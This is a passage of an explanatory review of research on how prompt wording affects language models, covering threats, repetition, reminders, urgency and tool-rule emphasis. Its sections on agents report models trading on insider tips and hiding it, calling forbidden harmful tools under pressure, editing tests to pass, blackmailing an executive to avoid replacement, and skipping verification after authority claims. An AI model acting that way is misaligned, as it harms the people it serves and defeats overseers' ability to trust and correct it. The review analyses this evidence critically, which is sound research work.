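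The prompts also differ in more than their threats. Every version, including the neutral one, includes a request for "a comprehensive response", which is a good control. But the version about reputation also casts the model as a senior expert and tells it to show "the thoroughness expected of your expertise level". That version produced the 1,336% increase, on policy questions with Claude. The model may write longer and more formal replies to it just because it is following those instructions.

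Samancioglu handled some of the statistics carefully, correcting for multiple comparisons with a standard method that aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the results it flags. Chance is therefore not the main objection to the study's larger effects. Samancioglu also made the data public and acknowledged that something other than the threat could have caused the changes. Changes in length and formality are plausible, and the study is reasonable evidence that high-stakes wording can cause them.

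The sample sizes are a bigger concern, because small samples miss modest effects and exaggerate the ones they detect. The paper's own formula calls for about 141 replies per condition, but half of the conditions had 18 or fewer and the largest had 106. The paper reports statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) above 99%, but it calculates this from all 3,390 replies together, even though each test uses only the replies from two conditions.

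The headline count is also confusing. The paper reports 176 significant improvements, but describes them in one place as 5.2% of replies and in another as 5.2% of conditions. The first description can't be right, because the significance test compares groups of replies. By the paper's own labels, harm was more common than benefit, with significant negative effects in about a third of conditions. But those labels are debatable, because the study counts a drop in confident wording as a weakness, and a more cautious policy analysis may well be better.

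In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and three smaller models on 1,305 tasks, with opening lines such as "Successfully completing this task will earn you a $1000 reward". A language model graded the replies. Rewards and threats had mixed effects on the grades, and the effects varied by model. Threatening a loss of money consistently made replies longer, and for every model except Llama it raised quality more than promising a reward did.

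Discouragement had a more reliable effect. When Nahum and colleagues told the models that a task was probably too hard and that there was no point in trying, the grades fell. But telling a model not to try also changes what the prompt asks for, so the drop doesn't show that encouragement would raise grades by as much.

### Tests on models from 2026

No study seems to have repeated the Wharton threats on models released in 2026. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) came closest with a test of rewards in *Artificial Effort*. They gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small Sudokus and counting zeros in a grid. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since overtaken by newer releases. In some prompts they promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and in others they stated that there was no payment.

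Average accuracy was 68.6% with the promise of money and 68.1% without it. When the prompt told the model that it was a human participant in a study, accuracy was 68.6% with or without the promise. Each wording was tested on 3,680 answers, so a half-point difference is well within chance, although the test could have missed a real gain of a point or two. On half of the tasks, the models already got 90% or more of the answers right, which left little room for improvement, but the promise didn't help noticeably on the hard tasks either.

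Belotti and colleagues seem to go too far when they argue that money can't help because a model has no effort to adjust and always does its best. Reasoning models can use more or fewer tokens on a problem, and Nahum and colleagues found that some incentives make replies longer. Belotti and colleagues also capped each reply at 2,048 tokens, including the hidden reasoning, and counted anything longer as wrong. If the promise of money had made a model think for longer, the cap could have hidden the benefit or even lowered the model's score. Their data support only the narrower claim that a small reward didn't help under those conditions.

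Incentives may matter more in open-ended writing. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers compared the quality of persuasive essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations that models wrote under different prompts. Direct exhortation, playing a relevant role and offers of harmful outcomes each made a significant difference. Offering outcomes that the models had seemed to prefer made no measurable difference. A multiple-choice test could miss effects like these because it scores only whether the model picks the right option, not how carefully it explains its answer.

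Multiple-choice tests like GPQA Diamond can also miss harm from threats, because they don't penalize guessing. A threat that makes a model less likely to answer "I don't know" won't lower its score. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested for this effect with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which had to label facts about people, such as their occupation, from short texts. When a text didn't contain the answer, the correct label was "cannot determine". Adding one sentence that demanded accuracy and threatened the model with evaluation made it more likely to supply a label that the text didn't support.

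## Repetition: giving the whole prompt, the question or a rule twice

People usually repeat an instruction for emphasis. But a second copy also changes which earlier text a model can use as it processes the prompt, and this can improve an answer even if the model doesn't treat the repetition as emphasis.

"Repetition" can mean three different changes to a prompt. A developer can copy the whole prompt, so that the model receives the passage, the options and the question twice before it answers. A developer can copy only the question. Or a developer can restate one rule late in a long conversation, many messages after the original. (Several sources asking for the same thing, such as a user and a web page, is agreement rather than repetition.)

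### Copying the whole prompt

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) pasted a second copy of each prompt directly after the first. They tested seven models in February and March 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. In the main experiment, they asked the models not to reason before answering.

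The researchers used five standard sets of questions on science, math and academic knowledge, and designed two more to show what repetition can do. In NameIndex, the model reads a list of 50 names and must give the 25th. In MiddleMatch, it reads a list of 40 entries, with many repeats, and must find the one directly between two given entries. Three of the standard sets were multiple choice, and the researchers ran each of these twice, once with the question before the options and once with the options first. That made ten tests per model and 70 in total.

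Repetition did significantly better in 47 of the 70 tests and significantly worse in none. The researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores every question that a model gets right with both prompts or wrong with both. If b questions are right only with repetition and c only without it, the usual statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

For example, if repetition fixes 30 answers and spoils 10, the statistic is 10. A value above 2.7 is significant at the 10% level, the study's threshold. At that level, chance alone would produce about seven significant results in 70 tests, roughly half of them losses, so it can't explain 47 wins and no losses. At least 33 of the wins came from standard questions, since the two specially designed tasks account for only 14 of the 70 tests.

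The gains on the special tasks were much larger. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite found the 25th name 21.33% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two. Three copies, joined by lines such as "Let me repeat that one more time", worked about as well as two on most tasks, but often much better on the two list tasks.

To test whether length alone helps, Leviathan and colleagues replaced the second copy with an equally long string of periods and told the model to ignore it. Accuracy did not improve, so the content of the second copy matters.

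Repeating the prompt didn't make replies longer. It didn't measurably slow them down either, except when the Claude models received very long requests. A model processes a prompt's tokens in parallel but writes its reply one token at a time, so extra input takes much less time than extra output.

### Why a second copy helps

These models read from left to right, since attention reaches only earlier tokens. Suppose the prompt is "Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee. Who is third?"

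1. The model processes "Cal" with only "Ana, Ben" before it. Nothing yet indicates whether the question will be about order, spelling or something else.
2. When the model reaches "Who is third?", it can look back at what it computed for each name, but it can't go back and process the names again with the question in mind.
3. If the prompt appears twice, the model reaches the second "Cal" after it has already processed "Who is third?" It can now compute that this name is the one the question asks for.
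4. At the end of the second copy, the model can draw on that result when it answers.

More generally, in a prompt of n tokens, the token at position i can draw only on the first i tokens. When the prompt is repeated, that token's copy at position n + i can also draw on the entire first copy, so every token in the second copy has access to the whole prompt.

This also explains why the benefit of repeating a multiple-choice question depends on its order. If the options come first, the model processes "Venus" before it has seen whether the question is about temperature, size or moons. A second copy lets it process the options again with the question already in context. Repetition adds less when the question comes first, because the model already has the question when it reads the options. As this explanation predicts, Leviathan and colleagues found larger gains when the options came first.

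The results suggest that repetition helps by giving the model better access to information. If it worked by signaling that the request was important, it should have helped about as much with either order. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not examine the models' attention, which they list as future work.

The benefit mostly disappeared when the models were asked to think step by step. In 28 tests with reasoning, repetition helped in five, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22. Models often start their reasoning by restating the question, so they write a second copy themselves. Repeating the prompt therefore probably helps little with a model that reasons by default.

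### Asking the same question again

A year earlier, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, found no significant benefit from repeating only the question. They tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and three smaller open models on 500 questions from each of three reading datasets, asking each question once, three or five times in four kinds of prompt. The table averages their published accuracy scores over the five models and three datasets.

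| Contents of the prompt | ×1 | ×3 | ×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, then question | 73.7% | 73.8% | 73.5% |
| Question with no passage | 39.6% | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| Question before and after the passage | 73.1% | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Passage, then question and paraphrases | 73.7% | 73.0% | 72.8% |

The largest gain for any one model was six points, when Llama 3.1 answered HotPotQA questions without a passage. With 500 questions, a score near 70% has a standard error of about two points. The study could therefore have missed a small benefit for a particular model, but the averages make a large one unlikely.

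Both studies included GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3, so differences between models can't fully explain the different results. The choice of what to repeat matters more. If the passage comes first, the model processes all of it before reaching the question, even if the question then appears five times. Repeating the entire prompt places the second copy of the passage after the first copy of the question, so the model can use the question when it processes the passage again.

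In the prompts with no passage, repeating the question repeats nearly the whole prompt. But it has to be answered from memory, and better access to the prompt can't supply a fact the model never learned.

The third row of the table is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Putting the question before the passage as well as after it lets the model process the passage in light of the question, yet accuracy was no higher than with the question only at the end. Most likely, the models didn't need the second copy. The answer to a reading question is often in a sentence that resembles the question, so a model can find it by looking back at the passage. On SQuAD, one of the three datasets, every model already scored at least 90% when the question appeared once. By contrast, a model has to keep track of every name's position to find the 25th of 50 names. The second copy therefore seems to help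 most when the model has to process many items in light of the question.

### How compliance changes with distance from a rule

A rule given at the start of a conversation has to share the model's attention with everything that follows. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 11 models followed such rules over 50 turns. The rules came from real conversations with chatbots and concerned the form and style of replies. Another model judged compliance.

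With one rule given at the start, average compliance fell by 26% from the first turn to the last. With three rules given at the start, the share of replies that followed all of them fell by 38%. When users added the rules one at a time, that share fell by 63%, but not all of this drop is due to distance, because a reply had to satisfy one rule at turn 1 and three by turn 50. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12% with a single rule.

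In another test, the user replaced the rule with a new one every ten turns. Each time, compliance returned to about its level at the start of the conversation, even at turn 41. So a model can follow a new rule even late in a long conversation. Compliance then fell faster than it had after the first rule, which suggests that conversation length also affects compliance. Canaverde and colleagues didn't test the effect of restating an old rule.

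Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that models stopped following some rules much sooner than others. In each trial, a model investigated a simulated software failure and read a policy file with eight formatting rules at turn 2. At a later turn, the user asked for a long report, and a program checked it against the rules. The table shows the share of reports that followed two of the rules. Nearly every figure is based on 30 trials.

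| Turn of the report | Mistral Large 3: include incident ID | Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | Qwen 3.5: no bullet points | Nemotron 120B: no bullet points | Gemma 4: no bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 73% | 60% | 77% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 53% | 37% | 43% | 100% |
| 13 | 100% | 37% | 30% | 43% | 100% |
| 16 | 100% | 33% | 27% | 60% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 27% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
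| 25 | 100% | 20% | 10% | 63% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less over time but keep following requirements. The evidence for this general rule is thin, because most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points. Mistral also used more code blocks over time, but it obeyed a ban on the word "however" in at least 90% of reports at every depth. And Qwen left out a required closing tag in more than half of its reports at every depth.

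One possible reason for the difference is that following some rules also repeats them. Each reply that includes the incident ID adds an example of compliance to the conversation, which the model can copy in later replies. A reply without bullet points is a less obvious example. Gamage acknowledges this possibility but favors the explanation that the rules receive less attention as text accumulates. In the study's statistical analysis, the amount of text predicted failures, but the number of turns did not.

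Visible examples don't always prevent a decline. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, analyzed 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A rule in the project's configuration file told the model to start every function (a self-contained block of code) with a short comment. With each further function in a session, the odds that the model added the comment were about 5.6% lower. If it starts at 90% compliance, which is odds of 9 to 1, ten more functions would bring it to about 84%:

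9 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 5.1, and 5.1 / 6.1 ≈ 0.84

The real decline appeared in only two of the three tasks that involved many functions. McMillan noticed it during the analysis and had not planned to test for it.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tested the effect of directly increasing a model's attention to its system prompt, without adding any words. The prompt told a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer only in French, while the user wrote in English for eight turns. The model stayed in French throughout 78% of conversations without the extra attention and between 84% and 91% with it. With only 32 conversations per condition, the difference could be chance. In a separate test that forced the same model to write long replies, the extra attention raised the share of replies in which the model discussed the instruction itself in the second half from 19% to between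 56% and 69%.

### Do reminders work?

*RefuteBench* (Yan, Luo and Zhang, 2024) includes an early test of reminders. In its conversations, a user corrects the model, for example by telling it to treat Leonardo DiCaprio as a citizen of Syria, and expects it to apply the correction from then on. Llama 2 13B applied such corrections 76% of the time when the user repeated the original question immediately afterward, but only 37% of the time after three unrelated exchanges.

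A remedy called recall-and-repeat has two steps. First, a small classifier finds the earlier correction relevant to the new question, and the software pastes it just before that question. Then the model is asked to repeat the correction before answering. In conversations with several corrections, the recall step alone raised the share that Mistral-7B applied from 12.91% to 68.83%, and adding the repeat step raised it to 74.16%. On translation tasks, the repeat step slightly lowered the scores of both Llama 2 models.

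Forgetting can't explain much of Mistral's improvement. In the simpler test with one correction, it usually rejected the correction from the start, applying it only 15% of the time immediately afterward and 16.5% of the time after three unrelated exchanges. The recalled text, introduced as "my previous instructions", seems to have made the model accept corrections it would otherwise have rejected.

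*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarizes two studies that are closer to ordinary rule-following and used programs to check compliance. In MMMT-IF (2024), users gave models up to six formatting rules during a conversation, and average compliance across three models fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average, which suggests that part of the difficulty was finding rules scattered through the conversation. In a 2026 study by Mittal, models missed requirements as more were added, and repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to 90–100%. Both studies put the second copy at the end, so its position may explain some of the benefit.

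Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested reminders on three open models that played customers of a shop or an airline. The reminders restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. The researchers measured drift as how far each model's next-token probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. Reminders reduced this difference by 6% to 12%. Another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character rose by 16% to 27%.

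Dongre and colleagues argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing forever. They fit a line to the change in drift D from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

If b is negative, drift tends to fall when it is above D* = −a/b and rise when it is below. In a rewriting task, reminders lowered D* from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version. The researchers interpret a negative b as a force that pulls the model back toward its goal. But random variation around a fixed average also produces a b of about −1, and several of their estimates are close to that. The data do suggest that drift didn't build up over the task's eight turns, though that is short compared with the 50 turns in SEQUOR.

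In the most recent experiment, *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. Each model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four models rated 18 symptoms in the latest messages, for a total score between 0 and 54. They compared giving no reminder with giving a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona, a copy of the full persona description, or a custom correction written by another model.

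| Reminder | When it was given | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

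Every kind of reminder slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Reminding the model when it showed signs of drift worked no better overall than reminding it on a fixed schedule. Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than giving a short reminder, perhaps because the model didn't have to go back to the start of the conversation for the details.

The effect of each reminder was brief. On the fixed schedule, the score barely changed over the four turns after a reminder, but it fell by about five points over four turns without one. The effect may have been brief partly because the software removed each reminder from the conversation after a single reply. If a reminder stayed in the conversation, its effect might last longer. Giving five reminders instead of three reduced the overall decline only slightly.

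These scores measure how strongly a character's traits come through, which isn't the same as compliance with a rule. A real student might also mention fewer symptoms as a conversation moves to other subjects. Still, all the conditions shared a scenario, so the differences between them are good evidence that reminders affect current models.

The tailored correction worked best, but it was not repetition. The model that wrote it had the full persona, the last four messages and the ratings for each symptom, so it could point out which behaviors were missing or overdone. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports a similar result for instructions about how to carry out a task. After models had skipped a required step, a single correction got them to follow the instruction in all 30 sessions under the default framing. The model learns from either kind of correction that its last reply broke the rule,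 which it would not learn from a second copy of the rule.

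## Urgency and high stakes in agent tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a database. It usually starts with rules about what it may not do. A later message about a deadline or the risk of a serious failure could make the agent more careful about those rules, or it could lead the agent to break them to finish the task.

An urgent message can carry information, tone or both. Tone is urgent wording that adds no facts about time or cost, while information changes what the best action is. Suppose an optional check catches a $10,000 mistake in 3% of cases, so it is worth $300 on average. An agent with plenty of time should run it, but should skip it if the delay would ruin a $1,000 laboratory sample. *Late but Valuable* (2026) discusses agents in this position, since a cell culture can't be left until a model finishes reasoning.

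Even a real deadline doesn't cancel a prohibition. If the check is compulsory, the agent should run it, miss the deadline and report why.

### The trading agent of 2023

In an early and much-cited test of agents under pressure, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 play an investment manager at a struggling firm. The model received a tip about a coming merger, traded on it and hid the reason from its manager. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the prompt supplied the role and its objective, so the experiment can't show that the model came up with a deceptive aim of its own. A more relevant result for rules under pressure is that the rate of illegal trades changed substantially when the researchers changed the system prompt from permissive to strongly discouraging, although the pressure to perform stayed the same.

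In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario with seven open models. Single agents traded on the tip in 41.5% of runs when the firm's survival was at stake, compared with an average of about 34% under four other conditions, which varied the risk of getting caught and the agent's earlier refusals. Working in a team made a bigger difference than the high stakes did. Under the same threat to the firm, teams of three agents traded on the tip in 95.6% of runs.

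### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) varied the pressure on models while keeping the task, tools and rules fixed. It gave 12 models simulated jobs in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources). Each of the 979 scenarios had a safe tool and a harmful tool. The prompt stated that either tool would complete the task, forbade the harmful one and described the damage it would do.

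Every call to the safe tool returned an error and a notice that the fault was in the software behind the tool. An agent could finish the task only by breaking the rule, and the right response was to give up.

An agent had up to 12 turns to work on the task before any pressure. It then received a message that raised the pressure, followed by up to 12 more turns, and so on through 12 increasingly severe messages. Each series used one of six kinds of pressure:

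- time, such as a deadline less than an hour away
- financial losses
- shortages of computing power, memory or reliable data
- threats to replace or restrict the agent
- offers of more influence and authority
- hints that nobody would notice a violation

The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent called the harmful tool at least once. Averaged over the 12 models, it was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% with pressure. The table gives results for six of the models. Its last column is a calculation explained below, not a result from the study.

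| Model | No pressure | Up to 12 pressure messages | 13 rounds at the no-pressure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 99.8% |

The comparison has a weakness. The score without pressure covers one round of up to 12 turns, but the score with pressure covers as many as 13 rounds. An agent that keeps failing with the safe tool has many more chances to try the other one, whatever the messages say. If p is the chance of a violation in one round and it never changes, the chance of at least one violation in 13 rounds is

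1 − (1 − p)¹³

For GPT-4o this gives 47%, almost exactly its score under pressure. The formula overstates the effect of repetition, because models misbehave much more often in some scenarios than in others, and a model that doesn't misbehave in one round probably won't in the next. The true effect of 13 rounds without pressure therefore lies between the first and last columns. Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash scores clearly above that range under pressure.

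The timing of the violations is some evidence that the messages mattered. More than 90% of GPT-4o's calls to the harmful tool came immediately after a pressure message, and some models cited the pressure as their reason. But GPT-4o also gave up in about half of the rounds, and each new message prompted it to resume, so a neutral message asking it to continue might have had the same effect. The study did not test neutral messages. It therefore shows that agents break rules more often over a long series of failures and escalating demands, but not how much of the increase the demands caused.

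When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of scenarios, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the violations. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised the average score under pressure from 46.9% to 64.2%, and o4-mini's from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the prompt still contained the same warning.

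### When the agent can finish without breaking a rule

In PropensityBench, obeying the rules always meant failing the task. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu et al., 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on tasks that an agent could always complete within the rules. The study independently varied whether the system prompt described the task as urgent (for example, because a release window was about to close or storage was about to run out), whether the rules were still in the agent's context, and whether a forbidden action was available. Each of the eight combinations had 150 runs.

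Urgency alone caused no substantial rule-breaking. Violations were concentrated in the two conditions where the rules were missing and a forbidden action was available, one with urgency and one without. The violation rate there reached 55%. In ten further kinds of task it was 62%, and restoring the rules while changing nothing else reduced it to zero in 250 matching runs. If those runs were independent, a true rate above about 1.2% is unlikely.

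The rules were missing because software had summarized the earlier conversation to save space, as it often does in long sessions. In a separate comparison, agents broke the rules in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the rules and in none when it kept them. Developers of long-running agents will probably benefit more from checking that summaries keep the rules than from removing urgent language.

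Ying and colleagues got a different result from PropensityBench, and any of three differences between the experiments could explain why. Their agents had a safe route that worked, their models were newer, and the urgency was in the system prompt from the start instead of being added after repeated failures.

### When the task is impossible

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, designed tasks in which the goal conflicts with the rules. In one example, a traveler has to be in Tokyo by 9:00, but a rule forbids flying and the fastest train arrives five hours late. They measured the average share of applicable rules that an agent satisfies at each step. Under high pressure, this share fell from 71.1% to 54.5% for GPT-4o and from 69.2% to 46.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

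Jiang and Tang also tested a common remedy, stating the rules prominently and repeatedly in the system prompt. For Qwen3-32B this raised the share under high pressure from 32.8% to 40.9%, but pressure still lowered it by 11 points, compared with 13 without the remedy. GPT-4o did slightly worse with the remedy at both levels of pressure. They report no margins of error, so the small differences may be noise, but emphasis clearly didn't cancel the effect of pressure.

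Their high-pressure tasks were also harder to complete within the rules, so these figures don't isolate the effect of urgent wording. One case study comes closer by keeping the same routes blocked but removing the urgent language. The agent declined to book a flight and explained that no permitted route existed, but this is a single example and doesn't establish how often agents would do so.

In a preregistered experiment, Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found no reliable effect of pressure on cheating. Five models wrote 20 small programs, each with a specification and five tests. One of the tests contradicted the specification, so an honest program couldn't pass them all. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or wrote special code to pass the contradictory one. The prompt mentioned repeated failures, a threat of shutdown, or neither.

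Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. The effect of pressure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The three models that cheated had only about 120 runs between them at each level of pressure, so the study could have missed a change of ten percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate also had little room to rise.

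Adding one sentence had a much larger effect. When Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification took priority if a test contradicted it, the agents cheated in none of the 280 runs, which covered the original five models and two more. The original prompt had asked for a program that followed the specification but had also made passing every test the condition for acceptance, and did not rank the two. The new sentence resolved that conflict without using capitals, threats or repetition.

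Time pressure appeared only in a separate part of the study, where models chose between an honest option and a shortcut in written dilemmas. They chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 answers when responding as themselves and in 64 of 700 when the prompt told them to assume human impulses such as stress and fear for their survival. Such answers poorly predict how models act, since GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas.

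Another of their results suggests why the timing of a pressure message may matter. The models chose between smaller payments now and larger ones later. Adding a sentence about pressure multiplied the rate at which they discounted future money by 2.8 in a new conversation and by 12.6 after a first set of answers. The model may treat a follow-up about pressure as a sign that its first answers should change. In PropensityBench, all the pressure came in follow-ups.

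Several recent models also refused to skip a security check when users pressed them to. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), two GPT-6 models, DeepSeek, Llama and Ministral 14B had to verify a request before making a change. None of them made the change without valid verification in 960 conversations each, yet they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. The much smaller Ministral 3B skipped the check in 58 of 672 conversations, mostly after the user claimed authority. In a different setting, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that classic persuasion techniques more than doubled how often GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, agreed to requests it would normally refuse.

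### Separating the deadline from the urgent wording

Most of these experiments can't separate the effect of information from the effect of tone. PropensityBench's messages about time combine a nearer deadline with worse consequences, more urgent language and closer monitoring. They also promise more resources, up to unrestrained access, which an agent could mistake for permission. Ying and colleagues' urgent prompts contain facts about deadlines and limits as well as pressure to perform.

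*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) most clearly separates the effect of urgent wording from that of knowing how much time is left. Pairs of agents negotiated under a real time limit. In one condition, the prompt stated the total time once, at the start. In another, the agents saw the number of seconds left at every turn. In the third, they were reminded at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency, but the reminder included no number.

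The agents reached agreement most often with the urgent reminder, less often with the countdown and least often with the single statement. With a limit of 360 seconds, the difference between the reminder and the countdown was far larger than chance would explain. So urgent wording can change behavior more than exact information about the time, although the reminder also told the agents what to do, while the countdown left them to infer that they should compromise sooner. Testing a countdown followed by a plain instruction to settle before time ran out would show whether the urgent tone itself helped. The results also measure agreement rather than obedience to a rule, and an agent that settles quickly may accept a worse deal.

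A real time limit can make agents skip checks even when the prompt has no urgent wording. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) compared time limits for three coding agents that had to write software tests, run them and repair any that failed. With 60 seconds, their average success rate was 10.5% in Java and 5.5% in Python. With 600 seconds, it was 92.4% and 91.4%. The agents could do the work, but under the shorter limit they often ran out of time before they had checked and repaired their tests.

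### The token countdown

Telling an agent about a limit can make it stop too soon. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarize its work for a successor, or cuts the work short. This happens most often when the surrounding software shows the model how many tokens remain in its context.

A countdown of remaining context can be a bare number, with no capitals, threat or request to hurry. When little context remains, the model may do best to summarize its work and hand it over, but doing so with plenty of space left is a problem. Anthropic advises developers to hide the count where possible. If they have to show it, a reassurance helps. In its guide, Anthropic suggests telling the model that it has ample context left and should keep working rather than stop because of context limits.

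Anthropic describes the behavior as rare and gives no rates, so readers can't tell from the guide how much the reassurance helps. The reassurance also combines a fact with an instruction, and either could be responsible for any improvement. If a developer adds it permanently, the statement becomes false near the real limit, and the session may end before the agent has saved its work.

### Internal states linked to pressure

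Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) looked for patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that might explain such reactions. The researchers had the model write stories about characters feeling different emotions, 171 in all, then recorded the internal activity typical of each emotion. They call these patterns emotion vectors but don't claim that the model feels anything.

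In one test, a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice, and only the size of the dose varied. As the dose approached a dangerous level, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker. These patterns can therefore respond to information about stakes without any emotional wording.

The "desperate" pattern grew stronger as the model repeatedly failed a programming task, and when it noticed that it was using up its token budget. In a simulated office, where the model played an email assistant about to be replaced, the pattern spiked as the model noted that only seven minutes remained and decided to blackmail an executive.

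To test whether the pattern influenced behavior, the researchers strengthened or weakened it directly, a technique called steering. An early, unreleased version of the model chose blackmail in 22% of runs without steering. Strengthening "desperate" raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. The same changes raised and lowered cheating on programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. (The released model rarely resorts to blackmail.)

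Weakening "calm" made the model cheat more and write outbursts in capitals, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes still read as composed and methodical. A developer who watches only for agitated language could miss the cheating.

Steering shows that these patterns can change the model's behavior, but not how much of an ordinary deadline's effect depends on them. The effects also didn't simply track the amount of emotion, since weakening the "nervous" pattern made blackmail more common. Anthropic suggests that this removed some of the model's hesitation. To test whether urgent wording works through these patterns, researchers could give an agent the same task with and without an urgent message, hold the "desperate" pattern at its usual level, and see whether the message still changed how often the agent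 broke a rule.

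## Emphatic tool rules that fire too often: guidance from Anthropic and OpenAI

Rules about when to use a tool have some of the strongest wording in system prompts. If a model answers from memory when it should have looked something up, it can be wrong without anyone noticing, so developers add capitals and "MUST" until the model does the lookups. The same wording can make a newer model look things up unnecessarily. Each unnecessary call takes time, costs money and adds text that the model has to process.

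Anthropic's general guide for developers, *Prompting best practices*, describes Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as more responsive to the system prompt than earlier models. Prompts written to make older models use a tool more often may make these two use it too often. Anthropic recommends softening the language, for example by changing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." to "Use this tool when..."

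Instructions can cause overuse even without capitals. Anthropic warns that telling Opus 4.6 to use a tool "if in doubt" makes the model overuse it. Anthropic suggests telling the model to use a tool when it would improve the model's understanding of the problem, rather than by default. If the model still overuses tools, the developer can lower its effort setting, which controls how much it thinks.

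Anthropic asks developers to treat advice that names a model as measured on that model, and to test it before applying it to another. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the advice about those two doesn't establish how Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2 responds to instructions in capitals.

### How a rule that helped one model can harm the next

A simple calculation shows how identical wording could improve one model's decisions and worsen another's. Suppose emphasis multiplies the odds that a model calls a tool by five, whatever the request. If p is the chance of a call with plain wording, then

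odds with emphasis = 5 × p/(1 − p)

The numbers below are invented. The older model rarely uses the tool unless pushed, while the newer one already uses it readily.

| Model and wording | Calls where needed (of 100) | Calls where not needed (of 100) | Right decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, plain | 50 | 2 | 148 |
| Older, emphatic | 83 | 9 | 174 |
| Newer, plain | 90 | 15 | 175 |
| Newer, emphatic | 98 | 47 | 151 |

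Emphasis adds 33 useful calls and only 7 needless ones with the older model. Because the newer model missed few calls to begin with, emphasis adds only 8 useful calls there, along with 32 needless ones. If the newer model is also more responsive to its system prompt, the multiplier will be larger and the result worse.

Softening the wording undoes this shift, so it will probably remove the needless calls but bring back a few missed ones. A clearer condition can reduce both errors because it helps the model tell which requests need the tool. Anthropic's "CRITICAL" example softens the rule but leaves the condition after "when" unchanged, so any vagueness in it remains.

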